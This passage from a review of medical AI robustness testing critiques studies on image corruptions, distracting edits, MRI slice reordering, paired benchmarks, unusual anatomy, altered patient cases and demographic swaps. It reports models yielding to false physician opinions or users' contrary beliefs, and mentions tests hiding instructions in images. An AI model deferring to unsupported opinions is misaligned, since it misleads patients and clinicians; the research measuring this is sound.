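The 20 corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, simulated fog and snow, JPEG compression, and changes to contrast and brightness. One replaces the picture with a blank one, which removes the visual evidence, so part of the measured loss in performance isn't a fault in the model.

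Distract-Bench tests the effect of irrelevant content in images, using 506 questions from two mathematics benchmarks and one college-level benchmark. Annotators first added true but irrelevant details to 100 images. GPT-5.5 used these as examples to write editing instructions for the rest, and an image generator carried them out. Experts checked the results and discarded any image in which the addition was false or affected the answer.

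In one example, the image shows three circles with radii of 3, 2 and 1 that touch each other, and the task is to find the area of the triangle joining their centres. The triangle's sides are 5, 4 and 3, so its area is 6. The edit adds an unrelated 30° angle inside the largest circle. A model that uses this as the angle between the sides of 5 and 4 will calculate ½ × 5 × 4 × sin 30° and answer 5.

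The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept. The corruption figures come from 1,304 questions in the two mathematics benchmarks, so the two columns cover different sets of questions.

| Model | Type | Kept under corruption | Kept with irrelevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Base | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| R1-OneVision | Reasoning | 86.6% | 85.2% |
| MM-Eureka | Reasoning | 91.6% | 88.1% |
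| MMR1 | Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Vision-R1 | Reasoning | 87.5% | 85.6% |
| OpenVLThinker | Reasoning | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Base | 92.4% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Reasoning | 92.0% | 95.3% |

Sun and colleagues also applied both changes to the same 506 questions. On average, the reasoning models kept 1.3 points more of their accuracy than their base models under corruption, but 5.0 points less with irrelevant content. Reasoning training therefore made these models more vulnerable to irrelevant content but not to corruption. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking still kept less of its accuracy under corruption than with irrelevant content, so irrelevant content doesn't always do more damage.

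Five of the six comparisons use the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so if it happened to do well on the edited images, all five gaps would look too large. The study's two OpenAI models differ in the opposite direction. GPT-5, which reasons, lost 3.6 points to irrelevant content, while GPT-4o, which doesn't, lost 7.5. They differ in much more than reasoning, but the result suggests that a stronger reasoning model isn't necessarily more distractible.

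Sun and colleagues report that models mention the added content more often in wrong answers, and take this as evidence that it misleads the models' reasoning. GPT-5 mentioned it in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its correct ones. But many of the wrong answers that mention it would probably have been wrong anyway, because GPT-5 gave such answers on 11.3% of all questions, about three times its drop in accuracy.

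The edits are also harsher than ordinary clutter, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to provide details that would lead to a specific wrong answer. Without human scores on the edited images, we can't tell how many people the 30° angle would mislead. Medical images are only one category in the benchmark, so the benchmark gives little direct evidence about side markers, measurements and other text on hospital scans.

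### Reordering the slices of a brain scan

An MRI scan of the brain is a stack of cross-sections, or slices, which a vision-language model usually receives as a series of separate images. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the order of the slices affects the model's diagnosis. The scans came from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half with a metastasis, a tumour that had spread there from elsewhere. Laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed every patient's diagnosis.

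Each patient had two kinds of scan, usually with about 20 slices per scan. T1CE scans use an injected contrast agent that highlights the active part of a tumour. T2 scans are sensitive to water and show the swelling around the tumour. The models had to answer glioblastoma, metastasis or "unsure", and state which side of the brain the lesion was on.

Khoramfar and colleagues reversed or shuffled the order of the slices, or moved those showing the lesion to the beginning or end. In separate tests, they reworded the prompt or swapped the order in which it named the two diagnoses. None of these changes altered the individual images. The table gives each model's original accuracy and the flip rate for its diagnosis.

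| Model | Scan | Accuracy | Prompt reworded | Diagnoses swapped in prompt | Reversed | Shuffled | Lesion first | Lesion last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T1CE | 80.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 11.1% | 3.3% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T2 | 63.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 21.1% | 16.7% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | T1CE | 72.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | T2 | 52.2% | 8.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 11.1% | 12.2% | 7.8% |
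| Qwen3-VL-32B | T1CE | 60.0% | 8.9% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T2 | 45.6% | 5.6% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 11.1% | 7.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | T1CE | 63.6% | 19.3% | 59.1% | 23.9% | 19.3% | 21.6% | 13.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | T2 | 47.8% | 27.8% | 67.8% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 45.6% | 26.7% |

MedGemma, the only model here with specialised medical training, was the least stable. On T2 scans, swapping the two diagnoses in the prompt changed its answer for 67.8% of patients, about the rate expected from picking one of the three answers at random each time. Under most of the changes, every model switched answers more often on T2 than on T1CE. Accuracy was also lower on T2, which fits the earlier finding that reordering answer options mostly affects uncertain answers.

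The other three models' flip rates are harder to interpret because the study does not report how often diagnoses change when the same input is rerun. The temperature was zero, which reduces random variation but may not eliminate it. Rewording the prompt gives a rough comparison. It changed GPT-5.4's diagnosis for 5.6% of patients on T1CE scans, the same rate as reversing the slices. For Gemini on T2 scans, reversal caused nearly twice as many flips as rewording, but with 90 patients, the margins of error overlap.

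GPT-5.4's results on T2 scans may be partly due to chance. Reversing the slices changed its diagnosis for 13 patients, 10 times from wrong to right and 3 times from right to wrong, which raised its accuracy from 52% to 60%. Every other change also raised its accuracy, even rewording the prompt. Khoramfar and colleagues attribute this partly to the low starting accuracy, which leaves more errors to correct. The original run may also have been unlucky, in which case almost any second run would have scored higher.

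Changes in the stated side of the lesion are better evidence that slice order matters. When the slices were reversed, GPT-5.4 changed the stated side in 28.4% of T2 cases. It swapped left and right in 20.5% of cases, and the other changes included switches to "bilateral" or "cannot determine". Rewording the prompt changed the stated side in only 12.5% of cases, so reversal probably accounts for much of the difference. The effect was much weaker in Gemini, whose answer changed in 13.5% of cases after reversal and 12.4% after rewording, with no left–right swaps either time.

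Slice order can carry legitimate information, though. Neighbouring slices help a reader see whether two bright spots belong to one tumour or are separate, and several separate tumours make metastasis more likely. Shuffling the slices makes this harder to judge, so it may be reasonable for a model's confidence to drop. Order also carries information in scans that record change over time, such as the passage of a contrast agent through tissue.

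Reversal is a fairer test because every slice keeps the same neighbours. The model loses only the direction of the series, which it can usually recover from the anatomy, since the eyes and cerebellum are near the bottom of the head. Reversal also doesn't mirror the individual images, so a lesion on the left stays on the left. The prompt did not explain the convention that the patient's left appears on the right of the image, so a model might name the wrong side, but it should name the same side in both orders.

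Khoramfar and colleagues also removed every slice that showed the tumour or the surrounding swelling. They prompted the models to answer "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Still gave a diagnosis, T1CE | Still gave a diagnosis, T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.1% | 27.8% |

These models abstained far more readily than those that Gu and colleagues tested without images, which were given no clear instruction to abstain. Gemini never abstained on the complete T1CE scans but did so for 41.1% of patients when the lesion slices were removed, so it often detected the omission. It still diagnosed a tumour without those slices in more than half of the patients. Distortion of the brain in the remaining slices might have hinted at a tumour, but it would rarely show which kind.

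### Pairs of questions and pairs of images

Paired tests require different answers, so a model can't pass them by ignoring the image.

Yan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Random?*, kept the image the same and changed the question. For each finding in an image, their benchmark ProbMed pairs a question whose answer is "yes" with one whose answer is "no". For example, one chest X-ray shows thickening of the lung lining in the upper and middle lung fields, and the "no" question is whether the thickening is in the lower fields. A model that answers "yes" to both gets no credit. ProbMed has 57,132 questions about 6,303 images, and medical experts who checked a sample judged 97.79% of its questions and answers correct.

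GPT-4o answered 76.31% of individual questions correctly and got both questions right in 55.60% of pairs. Both figures are calculated from the same answers, but the second uses a stricter scoring rule. If GPT-4o's errors had been independent, it would have got both questions right in about 58% of pairs, so the stricter rule explains most of the 20.71-point difference. Yan and colleagues instead treat the difference as a loss caused by the added questions.

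The pair score is still useful because, together with the individual score, it shows how the model fails. The two scores imply that GPT-4o got exactly one question right in about 41% of pairs and both wrong in about 3%. When one correct answer is "yes" and the other is "no", getting exactly one right normally means giving the same answer to both. GPT-4o therefore often failed to distinguish a real finding from an invented one.

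The results also varied greatly by subject.

| What the questions ask about | Random guessing | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 25.0% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| Organ | 25.0% | 68.1% | 71.7% | 75.7% |
| Any abnormality | 50.0% | 61.8% | 53.3% | 60.3% |
| Condition or finding | 35.7% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 27.9% |
| Position of the finding | 36.5% | 24.1% | 22.4% | 18.4% |

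The paper's title refers to the last two rows. A model that says "yes" to everything scores zero under this rule, while random guessing sometimes gets both questions right. A score below chance can therefore reflect a tendency to say "yes" rather than a lack of knowledge. Gemini Pro's errors on position fit this explanation, since about 77% of them came from accepting a false location.

When only the question is changed, a model can sometimes answer correctly without using the image. Yan and colleagues chose the false findings at random, so a model could sometimes reject one just because it is rare. *MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by changing the image and keeping the question and both answer options the same. A model that relies only on the text gives the same answer for both images, so it gets one right and the other wrong.

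The benchmark's image pairs come from a collection of about 80,000 radiology images. A widely used medical image encoder represents the two images in each pair almost identically, while a second encoder, trained only on images, represents them as clearly different. An encoder is the part of a vision-language model that converts an image into numbers for the rest of the model to use. GPT-4 wrote a question for each pair from the images' captions, and a radiologist corrected or rejected the results. The final benchmark has 176 pairs.

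| Model | Both images right | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 18.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.9% | 58.5% |
| o1 | 21.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6% | 67.1% |

The abstract states that every available model scored below chance, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored above chance in the paper's results. Even GPT-4o did better than its score suggests. It gave different answers for only 44 of the 176 pairs, but got both images right in 33 of those 44, so its main fault was failing to distinguish the two images.

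These scores are weak evidence of how often the models misread ordinary scans, because Sepehri and colleagues deliberately chose images that confuse an encoder. MediConfusion resembles an adversarial attack in this respect. The two images in a pair also differ in many ways, and sometimes show different parts of the body, so an error doesn't reveal which feature the model missed. Editing one decisive feature of a scan would reveal more, but the edit would have to be medically convincing.

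Both sets of scores are now mainly of historical interest. ProbMed's results cover models released up to 2024, and the newest models in MediConfusion's results include o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which several generations of models have since replaced.

### Naturally unusual anatomy

Images of unusual anatomy can test a model without being edited. A person with a horseshoe kidney has one fused kidney instead of two, and a person with polydactyly has extra fingers or toes. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) matched 100 images of such variants with 100 images of typical anatomy. They asked models the same simple questions about both sets, such as how many fingers or kidneys are visible. The preprint appeared in December 2025, and a later revision covers 25 models.

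Average accuracy fell from 71% on typical anatomy to 28% on unusual anatomy. The table compares some of the models with three medical students.

| Test-taker | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy | Gave the typical answer for unusual anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
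| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |

The three best models dropped by 26 to 41 percentage points, which the abstract reports as relative losses of 39–51%. The students lost only 8 points, so the unusual images can't have been much harder to read. Most of the models' errors were predictable. Across the models, 96% of answers about a fused kidney said there were two kidneys.

As a control, Mayer and colleagues corrupted all 200 images by reducing their resolution and contrast and adding noise. The gap between typical and unusual anatomy persisted. If poor image quality had caused the gap, degrading both groups should have narrowed it.

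Changing the text had a much larger effect. The researchers told three models that the image probably showed unusual anatomy and gave them the answer that this would imply. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on the unusual images, where the suggested answer was correct, and fell from 80% to 42% on the typical images, where it was wrong. GPT-5 often gave the suggested answer even when the image contradicted it, so the 95% doesn't show that it could recognize the variants. Mentioning only that the image might contain rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most of the models tested.

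Testing only unusual patients would also have been misleading. In a smaller experiment, Mayer and colleagues asked for clinical decisions, such as whether to follow a first-trimester ultrasound with a routine scan or a referral for genetic counselling. GPT-5 chose correctly for 88.6% of the unusual cases but only 22.9% of the typical ones. It tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct only when the anatomy was unusual.

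Natural cases reveal a bias that corruption and reordering can miss. A model that outputs "two kidneys" for every patient will pass any number of blur and noise tests on typical scans but fail on every horseshoe kidney. Natural cases also avoid editing artefacts and include variations that a tester might not think to create.

But two patients differ in other ways besides their number of kidneys, so natural cases isolate the cause of an error less well than an edit to a single scan. They would not have revealed that GPT-5.4 reports a lesion on the other side when the slices are reversed, because that requires two versions of the same patient's scan. The rarity of unusual anatomy also limits the sample. Mayer and colleagues had 100 unusual images for 34 questions, about three per question. GPT-5 scored zero on 16 of those questions, but so few images per question provide only weak evidence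 about any particular variant.

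## Altering the patient's story

A tester can change many things in a written case, including the patient's words, the test results and what other people say about the illness. The table shows six such edits to the MedQA case of the 27-year-old man with three days of pain on urination, whose correct diagnosis is chlamydia.

| Change | Example | Sound response |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "It's burned every time I pee for three days" replaces the exam's third-person wording | Still chlamydia |
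| Tone | Adds "Please hurry, I'm really frightened" | Still chlamydia |
| Irrelevant detail | Adds that his brother drove him to the clinic | Still chlamydia |
| Another person's wrong opinion | Adds that an experienced physician has ruled out chlamydia | Still chlamydia |
| Decisive fact changed | The urine culture grows acid-fast bacilli | Tuberculosis |
| Missing information | Leaves out his sexual history and urine results | Less confidence, or a question about what is missing |

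Filling in the last column is harder than making the edits. The facts of a case depend on one another, so a seemingly harmless edit can change the right answer or produce a patient who couldn't exist. A tester who overlooks this may count a reasonable response as a failure.

### Wording and tone

*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) studied how ordinary differences in the way people write affect a model's answers. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA and 921 from MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark. The baseline questions had no answer options, so the model had to name the answer itself. Another language model graded the responses. The table shows the accuracy after each edit and the share of questions whose grade changed in either direction.

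| Edit | MedQA accuracy | MedQA grades changed | MedXpertQA accuracy | MedXpertQA grades changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | – | 19.3% | – |
| Urgent, anxious sentence added | 58.7% | 13.6% | 18.8% | 13.4% |
| Rewritten in the first person | 59.6% | 15.2% | 18.8% | 13.1% |
| Test results and vital signs removed | 51.3% | 14.6% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Symptom history removed | 38.0% | 27.3% | 16.7% | 10.6% |
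| User states a contrary belief | 49.2% | 31.6% | 16.4% | 24.7% |
| User asks "Is answer X correct?" | 76.4% | 22.3% | 46.5% | 35.2% |
| Answer options shown | 82.1% | 28.3% | 23.2% | 24.1% |

The two tone edits barely affected accuracy, but they changed the grade on 13% to 15% of questions. If c is the share of grades that changed and d is the accuracy drop, then (c + d)/2 of the answers went from right to wrong and (c − d)/2 went from wrong to right. For first-person wording on MedQA, between 7% and 8% of answers went each way. The changes look like chance because they nearly cancel out. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so its answers vary from run to run and some grades would have changed without any edit.

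Removing the test results changed about as many grades on MedQA (14.6%), but 11.6% of answers went from right to wrong and only 3.0% from wrong to right. The share of changed grades alone is therefore a poor measure of harm.

Hiding the options lowered the model's score by 22.2 percentage points on MedQA and 3.9 on MedXpertQA, because the model could no longer recognise the answer or eliminate alternatives. Strict grading may account for part of the drop, since clinicians who reviewed a sample of the automatic grading decisions often found that a rejected diagnosis was close to the expected one. The high scores for "Is answer X correct?" are not comparable with the others, because a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

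Patients' questions are less tidy than exam questions, so Li and colleagues also collected 2,697 real questions from an online consultation service. A language model rewrote each as a neutral, third-person case description that ended with a single request for a diagnosis. It left out emotion, irrelevant details and the patient's own guesses. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then suggested diagnoses for both versions.

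To score these suggestions, three larger models generated reference lists of plausible diagnoses, highly likely ones, and dangerous ones a doctor should not miss. A diagnosis went on a list if at least two of the three models included it. The tested models suggested fewer diagnoses when the wording was neutral. A larger share of their suggestions were plausible, but they missed more of the likely and dangerous conditions. The shorter answers might suit a doctor who wants the leading hypothesis, but a patient deciding whether to go to hospital needs to know about dangerous possibilities.

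However, the rewriting also changed what patients were asking for. Many patients ask for several things, such as a diagnosis, treatment advice and reassurance, but the neutral version asks only for a diagnosis, so a model might reasonably give a narrower answer. When Li and colleagues removed only the guesses and irrelevant details, the answers changed little. Changing the format or tone had a larger effect.

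### Another person's wrong opinion

In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) added a false medical opinion to 1,273 MedQA questions and to a set of harder cases from Medbullets, an online resource for medical students. Each opinion dismissed the correct answer. They made it either definite ("Other physicians ruled out ...") or hedged (the answer "might not be" the correct one), and attributed it to either experienced or inexperienced physicians. They also told the model in the prompt that it was either a medical assistant or a medical expert.

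They tested five commercial models from 2024 and three open models with 8 billion parameters. Definite wording caused the most errors, and attributing the opinion to an experienced physician also increased them. Telling the model that it was an expert reduced errors somewhat, mainly in the commercial models. GPT-4o was the most easily misled, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In both the Claude and Gemini families, the stronger model was misled more often than the lighter one. The open models lost little accuracy and occasionally improved.

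Lim and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences teaches commercial models to agree with users. They did not test this, and the difference has simpler explanations. Weaker models have fewer correct answers to lose. The false opinion also mentions the correct answer while dismissing it, so a model that tends to pick whatever the prompt mentions could score higher.

In *Green Shielding*, the user's belief contradicted the model's first answer, whether or not that answer was correct. GPT-4.1-mini was initially wrong on about 81% of the MedXpertQA questions, so some of the user's beliefs may have been right. That would help explain why accuracy on that dataset fell by only 2.9 points. About 14% of answers changed from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right, so roughly seven in ten of the initially correct answers became wrong.

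Resisting an opinion can also be a mistake. In a clinic, an experienced colleague who rules out a diagnosis may have examined the patient. An exam question, however, is supposed to contain all the relevant facts, so a statement that someone has ruled out chlamydia, with no reason given, adds nothing. But if every opinion in a test is false, a model that ignores all opinions will get a perfect robustness score. A fairer test would include correct opinions too, as Mayer and colleagues did with their images of unusual anatomy.

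### Missing information

Lim and colleagues also used GPT-4o to remove one category of information at a time: demographic details, the history of the current complaint, past history, examination findings, test results, or other details such as who came with the patient. For MedQA, they excluded basic-science questions, which left 1,046. Removing examination findings or test results reduced accuracy the most, while demographic details mattered little. On the harder Medbullets cases, the history of the complaint mattered most, followed by demographic details.

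*Green Shielding* gives a different ranking for MedQA. Removing the symptom history lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 21.9 points, while removing test results and vital signs lowered it by 8.6. Some of the disagreement may arise because the two experiments divided the information differently. The questions also differed, since Li and colleagues used only diagnosis questions and showed no answer options. Test results may be most useful for choosing between four listed diseases, while a model that has to name the disease without a list may depend more on the patient's symptoms.

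Both experiments measured lost accuracy, but some loss is appropriate when evidence is missing. The commercial models that Lim and colleagues tested lost more accuracy than the open ones when test results were removed, perhaps because they had been using those results better. A more useful measure would be how often a model's response identifies the missing evidence and includes a question about it. The prompts made such responses unlikely because they required a final decision first and an explanation afterwards.

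Many of the real patient questions lacked basic information, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that asking a question or holding back would often be better than listing diagnoses. After the neutral rewriting, the models' answers were less likely to include a statement that there was too little information, although the rewriting was not supposed to add any. The answers also contained more claims about the patient that the text did not support. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "more cautious", but both changes suggest less caution.

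### A changed decisive fact

*Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) had six models write answer-changing edits to 150 MedQA questions themselves. (The paper is unrelated to the CheckList paper, which is also called *Beyond Accuracy*.) After answering each question, a model had to make the smallest realistic change that would make a specified different option correct, then answer the new version. An attempt was valid if the model switched to the specified option and an automated judge found the change small and plausible.

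One question asks for the loading dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a 50-kilogram man. The drug spreads through 60 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and the target concentration is 0.5 units per mL, so he needs 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. MedGemma had to change the question so that 3,000 units would be the correct answer, and it doubled the man's weight to 100 kilograms.

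Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

In 385 of the 672 failures, the model made a change but kept its original answer. For example, one question describes a man with typical signs of Crohn's disease and asks which biopsy finding is most specific to his condition. GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman and gave the same answer. It was right to keep its answer, but it should have proposed a different edit, because the patient's sex has no bearing on that finding and changing it could not change the answer.

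These results therefore measure how well a model writes a decisive edit, not how well it responds to one. The task may also have been impossible for some questions, because the specified option was the first one that differed from the model's answer. In the heparin question, one option is that the dose can't be calculated because the drug's bioavailability is unknown. No realistic change to the patient would make that correct, since a drug injected into a vein reaches the bloodstream in full. Edits written by clinicians, such as the culture that grows acid-fast bacilli, would test more clearly whether models respond to a changed fact.

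### Misleading familiar patterns

A decisive fact is easier to miss when the rest of the case suggests a familiar answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 multiple-choice questions written to exploit this. The questions are based on the *Einstellung* effect, people's tendency to stick to a familiar method when a problem calls for another.

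In one question, a blood pressure reading is doubtful, but the usual response of measuring it again makes no sense. OpenAI's o1 recommended a repeat measurement anyway and claimed that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. In another, the patient appears unconscious, and GPT-4o failed to choose the right first step, which is to try to wake them. Some questions give a test result near the usual treatment threshold but add a reason that threshold doesn't apply. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information.

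Five physicians took the test with a two-hour limit and averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%), and o1 (48%). Kim and colleagues give December 2024 as the cut-off for the models they tested, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

The physicians also found the questions hard. At least three of the five answered incorrectly on each of 20 questions. The physicians averaged 36% on those 20 and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the same 20 and therefore about 52% on the other 80. The questions that were harder for the physicians seem to have been little harder for the model.

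Given that pattern, some of the 20 questions may have had faulty answer keys. Kim and colleagues argue against this because flawed questions would have made the model's answers inconsistent, whereas over 15 runs DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of the questions and consistently wrong on 40%. But a model that gave the correct answer every time would also appear consistently wrong if the answer key were wrong.

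One of Kim and colleagues' main examples is open to doubt. In it, a patient with no brain takes a blood thinner, and the tempting answer is a brain bleed. They reason that without a brain there can be no bleeding inside the skull. But nobody lives without any brain. In the closest real condition, hydranencephaly, most of the cerebrum is missing but the brainstem remains, and blood vessels inside the skull can still bleed. A model that answers "brain bleed" could be applying sound medical knowledge to an impossible patient.

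Each question also comes in only one version, which includes the unusual fact. Models scored far better on standard medical questions from MMLU-Pro, but those questions differ in many other ways. To measure the effect of the misleading pattern itself, a tester would need a second version of each case without the unusual fact.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* summarises a test of the tool's advice on how urgently to seek care. *Nature Medicine* published the test that February. Clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, giving 960 responses.

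Across all test conditions, ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice for 52% of emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and patients close to respiratory failure to seek an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. But it recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions.

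The summary also states that failures were concentrated in non-urgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%). These percentages are probably the share of correct answers. If 52% of emergencies received advice that was not urgent enough, the other 48% received the right advice, because nothing is more urgent than the emergency department. By the same reading, ChatGPT Health was right about only 35% of non-urgent cases and recommended more urgent care than needed for the rest. These errors would matter even if the advice had been identical under all 16 conditions.

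The other results show how each condition affected the advice. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the recommendation in borderline cases was more likely to shift, usually towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). If the advice would otherwise have shifted in 5% of borderline cases, an odds ratio of 11.7 would raise that to about 38%, and the ends of the interval correspond to 16% and 66%. The effect is probably large, but its size is very uncertain.

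The patient's race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect. The tool may still treat groups differently, because the confidence intervals included differences large enough to matter to patients. The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, so one badly judged emergency could count as an error up to 16 times.

ChatGPT Health also showed a crisis message more often when the patient described no method of suicide than when the patient described a specific one. Patients who describe a specific method are generally at higher risk, so the message should be at least as likely to appear for them. The result resembles a failed directional test of the kind used in CheckList.

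### When a demographic change matters

Changing a patient's age, sex or race may or may not change the right answer. Bayes' rule shows why. For two possible diagnoses, A and B,

odds of A over B given the findings = odds of A over B before the findings × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the findings are if the patient has A than if they have B. Changing the patient's demographics mostly affects the odds before the findings are considered. Suppose A is four times as common as B in one group, while both are equally common in another. If a biopsy result is 100 times as likely with A, the final odds favour A by 400 to 1 in the first group and 100 to 1 in the second, so A is the right answer for both. If the findings are twice as likely with B, the final odds favour A by 2 to 1 in the first group and B by 2 to 1 in the second, so the answer should differ between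 the groups.

A tester could change the man with painful urination to a woman of the same age. Based on the pain alone, a bladder infection would then be the most likely diagnosis, because it is far more common in young women than in young men. The negative urine culture counts against it, so chlamydia is still the best of the four options. If the tester deletes the culture result and hides the options, the patient's sex again affects which diagnosis is most likely.

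A patient's age, sex and travel history are relevant when they change how common the possible diseases are and the findings don't settle the diagnosis. They can also affect the correct dose of a drug or whether the patient could be pregnant. Race is harder to justify as evidence because it is only a rough indicator of ancestry and living conditions. None of these details should matter when a test result has already established the diagnosis, unless the question is about something else they affect, such as treatment.

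Deb Purkayastha and colleagues tested the effect of demographic details by adding a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of each of their 150 questions. They used six versions of the phrase, one for each combination of two sexes and three racial or ethnic groups. The models' answers differed from those they gave without the phrase in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The rates listed for the six models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so this average would equal the overall 20.3% if both were based on the same measure.

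Many of the edited questions made no sense. One introduced a 45-year-old white male, but the rest of the case described a 25-year-old woman with painful double vision. MedGemma changed its answer for four of the six prefixes. For two of those four, an automated judge flagged evidence of a stereotype because the explanation favoured a tumour over multiple sclerosis. But multiple sclerosis usually begins in young adults, so raising the patient's age from 25 to 45 is a medical reason to consider other causes. The contradictory text may also have affected the model's answers.

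Another prefix introduced a patient at the start of a question about the statistics of a research study. MedGemma gave the same answer with all six prefixes, which Deb Purkayastha and colleagues present as an example of robustness. But the prefix had nothing to do with the question, so the result is weak evidence about how the model treats patients. The researchers acknowledge that the prefixes can conflict with the cases and that their results don't isolate the effect of race or sex.

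A patient's location can decide the diagnosis. *Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!* (Adiba and Beheshti, July 2025) describes a 66-year-old man from Johannesburg who has a fever and a rash after visiting a safari reserve. The possible diagnoses include tick-bite fever and malaria. If an edit moves him to a city without either disease and removes the trip, a sound model should suggest a different diagnosis.

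Adiba and Beheshti varied age, sex and location, with ages drawn from ranges between 1 and 80. They asked a judging model to score how strongly the answers linked diseases to these details, and treated a higher score as better detection of bias. But some of these links are appropriate, since a five-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same chest pain should receive different lists of possible causes. Their method also told the tested model to connect the patient's circumstances with risk factors before answering, so the model may have scored as biased for following the instructions. With GPT-4o as both the tested model and the judge, the bias score for location on one dataset rose from 0.085 on the original questions to 0.78 with this method.

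### Implausible patients and expert checking

Language models can edit thousands of cases quickly, so testers may want to use them to check the edits too. Adiba and Beheshti had five models rate their edited questions from 1 to 5 for factual consistency, clinical relevance and coherence. GPT-4o, which had made the edits, gave them higher ratings than GPT-4.1 did on all three criteria for all three datasets. For factual consistency on DiversityMedQA, a set of MedQA questions with altered demographic details, GPT-4o's average rating was 4.62 and GPT-4.1's was 3.94. The study's human evaluators, fifteen postgraduates familiar with generative AI, chose which answers seemed more biased but did not rate the edited questions.

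*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh et al., 2026) reviewed 33 robustness studies published between January 2023 and September 2025. Relevant experts took part in 19 (58%). The reviewers judged the tests clinically plausible in 11 studies (33%), partly plausible in 3 and implausible in 19. Expert involvement did not guarantee plausibility, since only 8 of the 19 studies with experts had tests judged plausible, compared with 3 of the 14 without.

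The reviewers counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician could realistically have put that question to a model, whether or not the information in it was true. Of the 19 implausible studies, 15 failed because they were designed to deceive the model, for instance with instructions hidden in an image. Three others used edits that don't occur in clinical practice, such as replacing a medical term with the word "[MASK]". For tests of missing information, Chang and colleagues recommend wording that clinicians use, such as "not documented".

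The last study classed as implausible swapped patients' genders. The reviewers consider a direct swap implausible unless it corrects or updates the patient's record. That seems too strict, because the tested model is given only the edited case, which describes an ordinary patient if every other detail still fits.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. The reviewers counted Kim and colleagues' study as plausible, although it includes the patient without a brain and its authors say that clinicians are unlikely to encounter such questions. They counted a study of how small talk affects ChatGPT's medical answers as an attempt to deceive the model, although patients often make small talk. A single label per study can't show whether each patient could exist, whether anyone would ask the question, and whether the answer key is right.

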